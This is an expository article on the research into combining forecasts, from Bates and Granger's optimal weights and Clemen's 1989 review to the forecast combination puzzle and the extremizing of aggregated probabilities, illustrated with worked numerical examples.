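# Combining and aggregating forecasts: research in the International Journal of Forecasting and its use on Metaculus

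## Combining forecasts up to Clemen's 1989 review

Forecast combination means merging several forecasts of the same thing into one by a fixed rule. The forecasts can come from people or statistical models, and the rule can be as simple as taking the average. A combined forecast is usually more accurate than a typical single one, and most of the research is about how to combine them. Much of it appeared in the International Journal of Forecasting, a peer-reviewed journal published since 1985 by the International Institute of Forecasters, an association of researchers and practitioners.

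The idea of combining forecasts is much older than the journal. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to its actual weight. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) goes back further, to Laplace, who worked out in 1818 how to combine two estimates of the same quantity but concluded that nobody could use the formula without knowing how the errors were distributed.

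A point forecast gives a single number, such as next year's inflation rate. Researchers often score it by its squared error, the square of the difference between forecast and outcome, so one miss of four points counts as much as sixteen misses of one point. A probability forecast gives the chance that a stated event will happen. The Brier score applies squared error to probabilities. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, squares the difference from the forecast, and averages the results over many questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% on every question scores 0.25.

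Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### The weights of Bates and Granger

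The modern literature begins with airline passengers. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, had two sets of forecasts of passenger numbers and asked what to do with both. Most statisticians and businessmen, they observed, would try to find the better forecast and throw the other away. That may have some merit when the aim is analysis. When the aim is to forecast well it is a waste, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information. It may draw on variables that the other forecast leaves out, or assume a different relationship between the same variables. (Bates and Granger warned that a difference of assumptions does not always make the combination better than the better forecast.)

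Their solution takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂², which for unbiased forecasts are the same as the expected squared errors, and correlation ρ. Give the first forecast the weight w and the second 1 − w. The combined forecast is then unbiased too, and its error variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

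Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Optimal weights minimize the error variance of the combined forecast. If two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the optimal weight on the first is about 0.70, and the combined error variance is about 0.882. The simple average has an error variance of 0.931, and the better forecast alone has 1. So the second forecast is worth including even though it is clearly worse. Simple averaging achieves 0.069 of the possible 0.118 reduction in variance, and it requires no knowledge of the variances or the correlation.

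The correlation matters a great deal, as the same two forecasts show when only ρ changes:

| Correlation of errors | Optimal weight on the better forecast | Variance with optimal weights | Variance of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.882 | 0.931 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 1.115 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.965 | 1.176 |

Above a correlation of about 0.61, the simple average does worse than the better forecast alone. At 0.9, the formula gives the worse forecast a weight of −0.35. This is mathematically correct, because when two forecasts share most of their error and one of them errs further, the gap between them suggests the direction of the shared error, and the formula moves the combined forecast the opposite way. According to Clemen, Bates and Granger nevertheless regarded negative weights as anomalous. Correlations in this range do occur. In a 1983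 study by Fildes and Fitzgerald, listed in Clemen's bibliography, the correlations among three judgmental forecasters of the balance of payments ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

For any number of forecasts, the optimal weights are

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

Here w is the list of weights, Σ is the table of all the error variances and covariances, and 1 is a column of ones. Wang and colleagues credit this extension to Newbold and Granger, and note that the combined forecast can never have a larger error variance than the best of its components. This guarantee holds for the true Σ, but in practice forecasters have to estimate Σ from past errors. The number of distinct entries to estimate rises from three for two forecasts to 21 for six and 55 for ten.

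### What the early tests found

In 1974, Newbold and Granger tested several ways of weighting forecasts of economic time series. Clemen reports that weights that depended on estimated correlations performed poorly. The practical lesson was to leave the correlations out, which makes each forecast's weight inversely proportional to its error variance.

The worked example helps explain this. When the true correlation is 0.5, assuming it is zero moves the weight from 0.70 to 0.60 and raises the variance only from 0.882 to 0.894. But if a short run of data gives an estimate of 0.9, the formula returns weights of 1.35 and −0.35, and the actual variance is about 1.42, nearly as bad as using the worse forecast alone. In simulations by Bunn and Topping in 1984, which Clemen lists, ignoring the correlation also helped when there were fewer than 30 observations, the correlations were positive and the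 variances were roughly equal. However, Rausser and Oliveira, forecasting visits to wilderness areas in 1976, did better with weights that used the covariances. Clemen suggests that the results differed because the sample sizes and correlations did.

Spyros Makridakis organised a much larger test, the M-competition. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) used up to 1,001 series on firms, industries, national economies and populations, and experts ran 24 methods on them. The organisers withheld the last 6 observations of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly one and the last 18 of each monthly one, and scored the forecasts against those observations.

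Two of the 24 methods were combinations of the same six others. "Combining A" was their simple average. "Combining B" used the general formula above, with Σ estimated for each series from the six methods' percentage errors during fitting. Both did well against the individual methods, and the simple average did better than the weighted one. Robert Winkler, one of the participants, thought it more important that the combinations performed well across most types of series.

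This was a hard test for optimal weights. Σ was estimated from one-step-ahead errors on the fitting data, but the forecasts ran up to 18 months ahead. Five of the six methods were also variants of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past values and counts recent ones most heavily, so their errors were probably very similar.

A follow-up study, *The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983), compared five procedures for estimating weights and found two that beat both the individual methods and the simple average. Clemen interprets this study as further confirmation that ignoring correlations is usually better. Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined forecasts of gross national product from four econometric models, and the simple average and a formula that treated the errors as independent were among the best performers. These results suggest that the main problem with the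 optimal formula was its estimated correlations, and they are much weaker evidence against unequal weights in general.

Researchers also disagreed about how many forecasts to combine. In 1978 the psychologist Robin Hogarth used the theory of mental tests to argue for consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, and more of them when they differ more. Libby and Blashfield reported the same year that most of the improvement came from the first two or three.

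The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. If all forecasts have the same error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of N of them has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Averaging cannot reduce the error variance below ρσ², and averaging N forecasts achieves 1 − 1/N of the possible reduction. That is half for two forecasts, two thirds for three, 83% for six and 95% for twenty. Libby and Blashfield were describing how many forecasts give most of the gain, while Hogarth was describing when to stop adding them. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001), a later survey by the Wharton School forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, reports that Libby and Blashfield also put the optimum at between five and nine judges.

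Averaging had much the same effect on statistical forecasts as on people's forecasts. In *Averages of Forecasts*, Makridakis and Winkler (1983) found with the M-competition series that accuracy rose as they averaged more methods, while the choice of methods mattered less. In Armstrong's reading, averaging five methods achieved most of the possible error reduction.

### Clemen's review

By the late 1980s the literature had become hard to follow. Robert Clemen, then at the University of Oregon, catalogued it in an annotated bibliography that the International Journal of Forecasting published in 1989. Its more than 200 entries total over 2,000 journal pages and 11 books, monographs and theses. Clemen said it was a catalogue and not a critical review, a distinction that matters when later authors cite it as a judgement on the research.

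Clemen's review is valuable in large part because it covers work from psychology, statistics and management science alongside forecasting research. Clemen found that researchers in these fields had often overlooked one another's work. Forecasters in the early 1970s apparently did not know that statisticians had already derived minimum-error combinations of estimates. The work in psychology began in 1924, when Gordon asked people to rank objects by weight and found that the averaged ranking was more accurate than the average person's. After some twenty years of debate, psychologists concluded that the improvement was a statistical effect of averaging and had nothing to do with group psychology. Clemen also covered the pooling of probabilities, which has its own formulas.

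Clemen called the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining makes forecasts more accurate, whether they come from judgment, econometric models or extrapolation. Simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complicated ones. The bibliography contains exceptions. Bischoff combined forecasts of six macroeconomic variables in several ways and concluded that, on average, the econometric forecast alone was superior. Bohara, McNown and Batts found that a combination can do worse than the best single forecast when that forecast is much more precise than the others. This is consistent with the algebra above. With a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1 for the better forecast, the simple average is less accurate than the better forecast alone once the other forecast's variance exceeds about 1.7.

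More elaborate methods had a mixed record. In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan showed that the standard weights amount to a regression of outcomes on forecasts, with no constant term and with the weights forced to sum to one. They proposed dropping both restrictions to get a better fit. Of the tests that Clemen lists, the unrestricted regression did slightly better in a simulation by Holmen. The restricted one did slightly better in Holden and Peel's comparison on economic forecasts, where the simple average also did well.

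The first open question Clemen listed was why the simple average works so well and under what conditions other methods work better. His bibliography already contained several partial answers. Einhorn and Hogarth had pointed out in 1975 that equal weights involve no estimation error and never give a worse forecast more weight than a better one. Kang had shown in 1986 that estimated weights can be very unstable. Others suspected that the economy kept changing, so that weights based on past data became outdated. Clemen treated all these explanations as speculation, and the problem later became known as the forecast combination puzzle.

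Clemen also asked for more research on combining by judgment and on using combined forecasts as benchmarks. Someone who already has forecast A should ask how much forecast B adds to it, which is a different question from which of the two is more accurate. Clemen cited a 1987 survey in which about 40% of firms said they frequently or usually combined forecasts, but suspected that many were only blending opinions informally.

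### The objection from misspecification

Some statisticians objected to combining forecasts. In the classical approach, a forecaster identifies the process that generates the data, then builds, estimates and checks a model of it before forecasting. Several discussants of Newbold and Granger's 1974 paper argued from this view that if combining an ARIMA forecast (one that extrapolates a series from its own past values and errors) with another time-series forecast improves it, the ARIMA model was misspecified and the forecaster should fix it. If two models each hold useful information, a single model should in theory be able to use all of it.

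This is right as a diagnosis, and economists were already using it. In 1972 Nelson combined forecasts from a large econometric model of the US economy with simple ARIMA forecasts. Both received significant weights, so the large model had left out information contained in the past values of the series. Longbottom and Holly later recommended combining as a stopgap while the modeller repairs the model.

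The objection is weaker as a reason not to combine forecasts. Clemen conceded that a combination is an admission of failure from the conventional viewpoint. But he doubted that the ideal single model was within reach, since more complicated models do not always forecast better. In 28 of the 39 studies that Armstrong reviewed in 1984, sophisticated extrapolation methods were no more accurate than simple ones.

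Clemen's main reply was Bayesian. In the framework that Peter Morris developed in the 1970s, a decision maker with several forecasts treats each one as data for updating a prior belief about the outcome, without having to claim that any of the models is true. In the same issue of the journal, Winkler (1989), in *Combining forecasts: A philosophical basis and some current issues*, also treated forecasts as information and combination as the aggregation of information.

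The reply justifies combining forecasts but gives little help with how to combine them. Morris's method requires the decision maker to specify how all the forecasters' errors behave jointly, which Clemen admitted is difficult in practice. Bordley's Bayesian version of the two-forecast problem, published in 1982, gave essentially the same weights as Bates and Granger, so a Bayesian who knows little about the correlations has much the same trouble choosing weights as anyone else.

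Clemen concluded, "We no longer need to justify this methodology." In a comment printed directly after the review, *Combining Forecasts: The End of the Beginning or the Beginning of the End?*, Armstrong (1989) agreed that over 200 studies showed consistent gains, but called them modest. He added that the research had not defined well when combining is most effective, or which way of combining suits which situation. Armstrong proposed rule-based forecasting, in which explicit rules would set out those conditions and specify the combination to use.

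The gains from combining are more modest when measured against the best component forecast than against the typical one. In 30 studies that Armstrong later assembled, equal weights cut the error by an average of 12.5% relative to the typical component, with a range from 3% to 24%. In the worked example above, the simple average's squared error is about 25% below the mean of the two forecasts' errors, but only 7% below that of the better forecast.

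## Why simple averages beat estimated weights, 1989 to 2025

Stock and Watson (2004) gave the name "forecast combination puzzle" to Clemen's open question about why the simple average works so well. Their paper, *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from individual predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregression, which forecasts growth from its own past values. Combinations of them often beat the autoregression, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, were least sensitive to the individual forecasts' recent performance.

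Stock and Watson gave the name "forecast combination puzzle" to the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones that adapt to the data, as Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) recount in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. The finding is puzzling because the optimal formula can produce equal weights, so it should never do worse than they do. Stock and Watson also found their result hard to square with the theory for a stationary environment, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Past accuracy ought to be a good guide to the weights there.

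### The cost of estimating a weight

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to the error in estimating weights from a limited number of past forecasts. They supported this with simulations and by reexamining a 2003 study by Stock and Watson. They concluded that the simple average's advantage in that study was too small to matter in practice.

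In the earlier example, with error variances of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the optimal weight of about 0.70 lowered the combined variance from the simple average's 0.931 to 0.882. A weight that differs from the optimum by d adds d² times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, which is 1.275 here. Equal weights differ from the optimum by 0.196, which adds 0.049 to the variance.

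An estimated weight differs from the best weight by a random amount. If a forecaster estimates the weight by regression from T past errors, its variance is roughly 0.882/(1.275T), which raises the expected error variance of the combined forecast by 0.882/T. Estimated weights break even with the simple average when T is 18, where this increase is 0.049, or when T is 20 with a correction for small samples. With fewer past forecasts, the simple average is more accurate on average. A quarterly series takes about five years to reach the break-even point, and even after 40 quarters, estimated weights lower the error variance by only about 3% relative to the simple average.

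Smith and Wallis also supported the old advice to ignore the correlation between errors, which makes the estimated weight much more stable. The table gives approximate expected error variances for the same two forecasts, assuming normally distributed errors:

| Past forecasts | Equal weights | Weights that ignore the correlation | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.970 |
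| 20 | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.926 |
| 50 | 0.931 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.931 | 0.896 | 0.891 |
| No limit | 0.931 | 0.894 | 0.882 |

Weights that ignore the correlation beat equal weights after only six or seven past forecasts, and the full formula needs about 55 to overtake them. As in the early tests, the estimated correlations cause most of the trouble.

Estimating weights adds more error when there are more forecasts to combine. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, give the added error variance as (m − 1)/T times the optimal error variance, where m is the number of forecasts and T the number of past rounds. The weights must sum to one, so only m − 1 need estimating, and the regression fits each one partly to noise. With ten forecasts and 40 past rounds, the added variance is 9/40, or 22.5%, of the optimal error variance.

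Qian and colleagues found losses in accuracy of this size in real data. They combined the forecasts of 13 or 14 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists, from 1968 to 1990. They estimated the initial weights from the first 25% of the period, about 22 surveys. Regression weights gave squared errors 64% to 117% larger than the simple average's, depending on the variable and on how they filled in missing forecasts. Weights that ignored the correlations did as well as the simple average or up to 5% better.

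### Random weights

The textbook derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, although in practice forecasters compute them from data. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, redid it with random weights. They found that a combination of two unbiased forecasts, y₁ and y₂, can itself be biased. The bias is

cov(w, y₁ − y₂)

where w is the estimated weight on y₁. If w tends to come out high when y₁ is above y₂, the combined forecast is too high on average. When the weight is independent of the current forecasts, this bias disappears, but the variance still rises by var(w) times the variance of y₁ − y₂. That is the cost in the example above. The guarantee that an optimal combination is at least as good as its best component therefore fails once the weights are estimates.

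Claeskens and colleagues then measured these effects in simulations with 30 past observations and a million repetitions. The series depended on its own last two values. One forecast used the latest value and the other used the value before it.

When the two forecasts were equally accurate, estimated optimal weights gave an error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights did, close to the 1/30 increase that the formula predicts. When one forecast was much better than the other, estimated weights beat equal weights by up to about 15%. The two methods tied in a run where the estimated weight on the first forecast averaged 0.27. Squared bias was negligible in every run, so almost all of the error added by estimating the weights came from extra variance.

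### How much optimal weights can gain

Estimation error explains the puzzle only if optimal weights, even when known exactly, would be little better than equal weights. Elliott and Liao examined this with forecasts of real GDP from the same US survey. The forecasters had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors, which limits the benefit of optimal weights. Among 6,648 groups of three forecasters with more than 40 surveys in common, equal weights beat estimated ones out of sample in about half. Many of these groups share members, so they provide far less evidence than 6,648 separate tests would, but the result suggests that neither method has a reliable advantage with three forecasters and a fairly long record.

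Equal weights can be exactly optimal even when the correlations between forecast errors differ from pair to pair. This happens when each forecast's error variance plus its covariances with all the others is the same for every forecast. Many patterns of errors meet this condition or come close to it.

Elliott and Liao also drew correlation tables at random, keeping the error variances equal and ruling out negative correlations and negative optimal weights. In the large majority of draws, optimal weights lowered the expected squared error by less than 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past observations, estimating the weights raised the expected squared error by 6%, which was more than nearly all of these gains. Even with 200 observations, the increase was larger than about 90% of the gains.

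Part of every forecast error comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, and no weighting removes it. This part also makes good weights harder to estimate from past errors, because it adds noise to them, and it doesn't increase the gain from better weights.

Under the same restrictions, Elliott and Liao worked out that the simple average does worst when a few forecasts have independent errors and the rest are nearly copies of one another. The optimal weights then discard the near-copies and average the independent forecasts. If two of eight forecasts are independent and six are near-copies, the six get three quarters of the weight in a simple average, although together they contain little more information than one forecast. In the simulations of this case, the simple average had a mean squared error of 1.73, compared with 1.50 for optimal weights. Regression weights estimated from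 100 observations reached 1.61, and using those observations to choose the best subset of forecasts to average reached 1.53.

The subset search did worse than the simple average when only one of the eight forecasts was redundant, scoring 1.21 against 1.16, and when the correlations were random. Discarding forecasts is most promising when there are independent reasons to think that they duplicate one another, such as a shared model or shared data.

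The finding of small gains depends heavily on ruling out negative weights. When Elliott and Liao allowed them, with seven forecasts and 100 observations, estimated weights reduced the mean squared error from 1.47 to 1.40, a gain of about 5%. Bates and Granger thought negative weights anomalous. A forecaster who rules them out gives up some accuracy in theory but avoids the formula's most unstable results.

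### Structural breaks

All of these calculations assume that the forecasts' relative accuracy stays the same. If it changes, a long record gives precise estimates of weights that are out of date. The relative accuracy of Stock and Watson's individual forecasts did change over time, so structural breaks (sudden changes in how a series behaves) are a natural explanation for their result.

Qian and colleagues simulated a series of 150 observations whose behaviour changed after the 50th and the 100th. They combined forecasts from six autoregressions and compared three weighting methods with the simple average. The first method estimated the weights by regression, and the second used past error variances but no correlations. The third, AFTER, shifts weight towards the forecasts with the best record and is designed only to match the best single forecast.

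| Observations used for the weights | Regression | Variances only | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past observations | 2.6% worse | 0.5% worse | 4.7% worse |
| Latest 40 | 6.0% worse | 0.8% better | 0.9% better |
| Latest 20 | 64% worse | 2.0% better | 4.8% better |

With weights estimated from the full history, all three methods were less accurate than the simple average. Using only recent observations made the weights more current but also noisier. On balance this helped the two simpler methods, but regression performed poorly with so little data.

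This seems to conflict with Stock and Watson, whose best combinations depended least on recent performance. The results probably differ because of how long good performance lasts. In the simulation, a model that became more accurate stayed that way for 50 observations, so the latest 20 were informative. If the ranking of the forecasts changes every few quarters, as it may in economic data, performance over a short window mostly reflects luck.

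### Screening and the choice of method

Researchers usually remove poor forecasts before they compare ways of combining the rest, and Qian and colleagues argued that this favors the simple average. They built regression models from up to 20 variables, only seven of which mattered, and varied how many models they kept. When they kept the best 10%, AFTER and the simple average were within 1% of each other. When they kept 80%, AFTER was 3% to 5% better than the simple average, while regression weights were 14% to 16% worse. Adding a useless or duplicate forecast also made the simple average less accurate but barely affected AFTER.

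Simple averages have a reputation for robustness partly because people carefully chose which forecasts to include. Professional forecasters do some of this screening themselves by discarding their bad models before they answer a survey. Qian and colleagues also suspected publication bias, because researchers have little reason to write about a simple average that performs poorly. They did not measure the size of this bias.

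They also argued that many studies compare methods with different goals. If one forecast already uses all the relevant information, a combination can at best match it, and estimating a full set of weights is wasted effort. If each forecast has different information, a combination can beat them all, and a method that looks for the single best forecast misses that improvement. Their solution was to run AFTER a second time, using the simple average, the first AFTER forecast and the regression combination as inputs.

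On the US survey data, this two-stage method's squared errors were 5% to 10% smaller than the simple average's for inflation, with the largest gain at the shortest horizon. They were about 2% smaller for unemployment and 1% to 3% larger for GDP growth. These results support the claim that including the simple average as a candidate limits the losses from weighting. That is a narrower claim than Qian and colleagues' conclusion that the method largely solves the puzzle.

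### Differences that tests cannot detect

Another possibility is that better weights do help but researchers fail to detect the improvement. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two models whose best combination gave one of them a weight of 0.25. They used half of each sample to estimate the models and the weight, and the other half to test whether equal weights were less accurate. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the standard test detected the difference less than half the time.

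The loss in accuracy from a wrong weight grows with the square of its distance from the optimal weight, so quite different weights can produce nearly the same accuracy. Frazier and colleagues proved that if the distance between two weightings shrinks faster than T^(−1/4) as the sample size T grows, the chance that the test finds any difference falls to zero.

In the two-forecast example, a study would need about 200 test forecasts to have a 50% chance of showing that the optimal weights beat equal ones at the 5% level. This assumes that the optimal weights are known and that the errors are normal and independent over time. Estimated weights start to beat equal ones after about 20 past forecasts. Between these two points, weighting helps, but a typical study would report no significant difference.

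Because the tests have low power, a finding of "no significant difference" does not mean the methods are equally accurate. Low power can hide a real advantage of estimated weights, but it cannot explain the cases where the simple average had clearly smaller errors, such as the regression results on the US survey.

Frazier and colleagues attributed the puzzle to the usual practice of fitting each model separately and then estimating the weights. They recommended estimating the models' parameters and the weights together, and showed with daily stock returns that this removed the puzzle. Their method requires access to the models, so it doesn't help someone who receives finished forecasts from a panel of economists.

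### European experts and the M4 competition

*Combining expert forecasts*, by Genre, Kenny and colleagues (International Journal of Forecasting, 2013), used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters to compare the simple average with a wide range of alternatives, including trimmed means, weights based on past performance and regression weights. Few of the alternatives beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment, according to a summary by Wang and colleagues. Some of the more complicated methods looked promising, but Qian and colleagues report that the improvement became unclear once the evaluation included the financial crisis. The crisis was a severe test for weights based on calmer years.

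Simple combinations again did well in the M4 competition, a successor to the M-competition that used 100,000 series. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and that the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. The median also requires no estimated weights, and it is less sensitive to extreme forecasts than the mean. Findings differ on whether the mean or the median is more accurate.

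Even so, a method with estimated weights came second overall, ahead of that median. Montero-Manso and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, trained a model to weight standard forecasting methods using features of each series, such as trend and seasonality. The estimation-error explanation fits this result well, because a single quarterly series may provide a few dozen past errors, whereas this model learned one weighting rule from many thousands of series.

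### When weights are worth estimating

How much data a forecaster needs depends mostly on how unequal the forecasts are. With two forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, the break-even points for the full formula are approximately:

| Error variance of the worse forecast relative to the better | Past forecasts needed to match equal weights |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 330 |
| 1.2 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 |

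The last figure is rough because the approximation is poor in such small samples. Still, even a short record is enough to justify unequal weights when one forecast has twice the error variance of the other, while most economic series will never be long enough to justify them when the difference is 10%.

These figures are for a single weight and a stable record. A panel of twenty forecasters who joined at different times and answered different questions is much further from the point where estimated weights match a simple average. The same problem affects weighting people by track record on forecasting sites such as Metaculus. For such a panel, the evidence favours removing obvious duplicates and averaging the rest. If the record is long enough to show that some forecasters are consistently better, weights based on past error variances are a safer next step than the full formula.

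## Aggregating probabilities and making them more extreme

Averaging point forecasts works because errors in opposite directions cancel. But averaging probabilities can understate the confidence that the combined evidence supports. If two people each forecast 70% from different evidence, someone with all of that evidence would usually be more confident than either of them, even though the average is still 70%.

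*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip of the coin come up heads, so each says 2/3. The right aggregate is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

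A similar example in Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. The event is heads on tomorrow's flip. A forecaster who has seen one head again says 2/3, but two heads from separate flips now justify only 3/4. So knowing that the forecasters' evidence is separate isn't enough to determine the combined probability.

In the basket example, the simple average errs toward 50%, even though each forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the forecasters see separate flips. Anyone who sees tails knows that the coin is fair and gives a 0% chance that it is two-headed. When both see heads, the average is 67%, but the coin is two-headed 80% of the time. When only one sees heads, the average is 33%, but the coin is never two-headed.

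Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of probabilities, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool, is underconfident whenever the forecasts are calibrated and differ from one another. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome (1 or 0) equals the forecast's variance, so the pool's covariance with the outcome is the weighted average of the forecasts' variances. The pool's variance is smaller than that average because differing forecasts partly cancel. The frequency of the event therefore rises by more than one point, on average, for each point that the pool rises. For two forecasts with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, it rises by 1.33 points.

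Strictly, the pooled forecast is too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. The base rate is 50% for the basket but often differs from 50% for real questions.

### Noise and missing information

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives random error as one of two causes of underconfident aggregates. Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so a forecaster who should say 95% can err much further down than up, and these errors pull the average towards the middle.

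Log odds remove those limits. The log odds (or logit) of a probability p are

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Log odds are zero at 50%, about 4.6 at 99% and about −4.6 at 1%, and they have no upper or lower bound. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and three forecasters have errors of −2, 0 and +2 in log odds. Their forecasts are then 72%, 95% and 99.3%. The mean probability is 89%, while the median and the average log odds converted back to a probability are both 95%.

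The other cause is missing information. Forecasters who know they have only part of the evidence sensibly stay closer to 50%, and this affects the mean, the median and the averaged log odds. Suppose five people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that justifies 60%. All three aggregates are 60%. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, each multiplies the odds by 1.5 under Bayes' theorem, so all five together justify odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88%.

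Correcting for missing information requires extremizing, which means moving the aggregate away from 50%, or another baseline, towards 0% or 100%. Baron and colleagues showed that the same kind of transformation can approximately correct both distortions, with different settings for the mean and the median. Noise doesn't pull the median towards 50%, so comparing the median with the mean can in principle help to separate the effects of noise from those of missing information.

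### The logit aggregator

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, published a rule with a single parameter in the International Journal of Forecasting. Their model treats each forecaster's log odds as a shrunken and noisy version of the log odds that the group's information supports:

logit(pᵢ) = X/a + eᵢ

Here X is the well-informed log odds, a is the amount of shrinkage, and eᵢ is a normally distributed error with mean zero. The most likely value of X/a is the one with the smallest squared distance from the forecasts, which is their average log odds. Multiplying by a gives the estimate of X:

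logit(p̂) = a × the average of logit(pᵢ)

The logit aggregator's last step converts the result back to a probability. The whole procedure is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds and raising it to the power a. It only averages the forecasts when a = 1 and extremizes the average when a is above 1.

Forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% have log odds of 0.405, 0.847 and 1.386, which average 0.880. The mean probability is 70%. The logit aggregator gives:

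| Factor a | Aggregate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% |
| 1.16 | 73.5% |
| 1.73 | 82.1% |
| 2 | 85.3% |
| 3 | 93.3% |
| 3.92 | 96.9% |

The choice of a affects the result here far more than switching from probabilities to log odds, which barely changes it. With a = 3, the rule adds the three log odds, which is right if the forecasters started from 50% and share no evidence. Using a = 2 instead of a = 1 improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 78% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts of 70.7% and 85.3%.

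A forecaster cannot estimate a from the forecasts on one question, because doubling both X and a leaves X/a unchanged and the model fits those forecasts equally well. Estimating a requires questions that have already resolved. But a is only one number, so estimating it leaves less room for overfitting than estimating a full set of weights.

The 2014 test used forecasts by over 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. The logit aggregator beat several widely used rules, including the mean, the median, the unextremized average of log odds, and Ranjan and Gneiting's method of extremizing the average probability with a beta distribution. Sevilla (2021) reports in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* that the best values of a lay between 1.161 and 3.921. For the three forecasts above, those two values give 73.5% and 96.9%. The result is good evidence for some extremizing on questions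 like these, but the best amount remains very uncertain. Sevilla also warned that choosing the factor in hindsight risks overfitting.

A companion paper gives a more detailed comparison on a larger dataset. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, used 2,365 forecasters and 166 questions that ran between September 2011 and May 2013. They tested each rule on questions that they had not used to fit it, and gave every question equal weight:

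| Rule | Brier score | Spread of scores across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.102 | 0.108 |
| Beta-transformed average | 0.091 | 0.157 |
| Logit aggregator | 0.090 | 0.159 |
| Log odds tracked over time, not extremized | 0.089 | 0.116 |
| Log odds tracked over time, extremized | 0.082 | 0.142 |

The first three rules also smoothed the aggregate over time, and the logit aggregator had a separate factor for each of five levels of self-rated expertise. The logit aggregator's score was about 12% lower than the average's, but a statistical model that tracked log odds over time did as well without extremizing. Adding corrections for underconfidence to that model cut its score by a further 8%. The extremized rules had more variable scores because confident forecasts that turn out wrong are penalized heavily.

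The test also favored rules that move forecasts away from 50%. The researchers reversed some questions so that exactly half resolved yes, which made 50% the right baseline. They also changed forecasts of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because the log odds of certainty are infinite.

All five expertise groups were underconfident as groups, and the most expert group was the least underconfident. The individuals may not have been underconfident, because averaging the forecasts of calibrated or even overconfident people can produce an underconfident forecast.

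### How overlapping information changes the factor

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar criticized earlier extremizing methods, including the logit aggregator, as ad hoc corrections. The usual averages follow from a model in which every forecaster measures the same true probability with independent errors, and extremizing then corrects for what that model gets wrong. Satopää and colleagues instead model the forecasters' information directly.

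In the partial-information model, a large pool contains many small pieces of evidence for and against an event. The event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and gives a calibrated probability based on that part. The best possible aggregate is the probability given by an imaginary oracle who sees everything that any of the forecasters sees. The right amount of extremizing is the distance the average has to move to match the oracle's probability.

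The calculation uses probits, which convert probabilities to points on a normal curve and behave much like log odds. Suppose each of N forecasters sees a share δ of the pool, and any two have a fraction λ of their information in common. The best aggregate that uses only their forecasts multiplies the average probit by

g√(1 − δ) / √(1 − gδ), where g = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

If each forecaster sees a tenth of the pool, the factors are:

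| Fraction of information in common | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.66 | 3.51 |
| 50% | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| 75% | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.10 |
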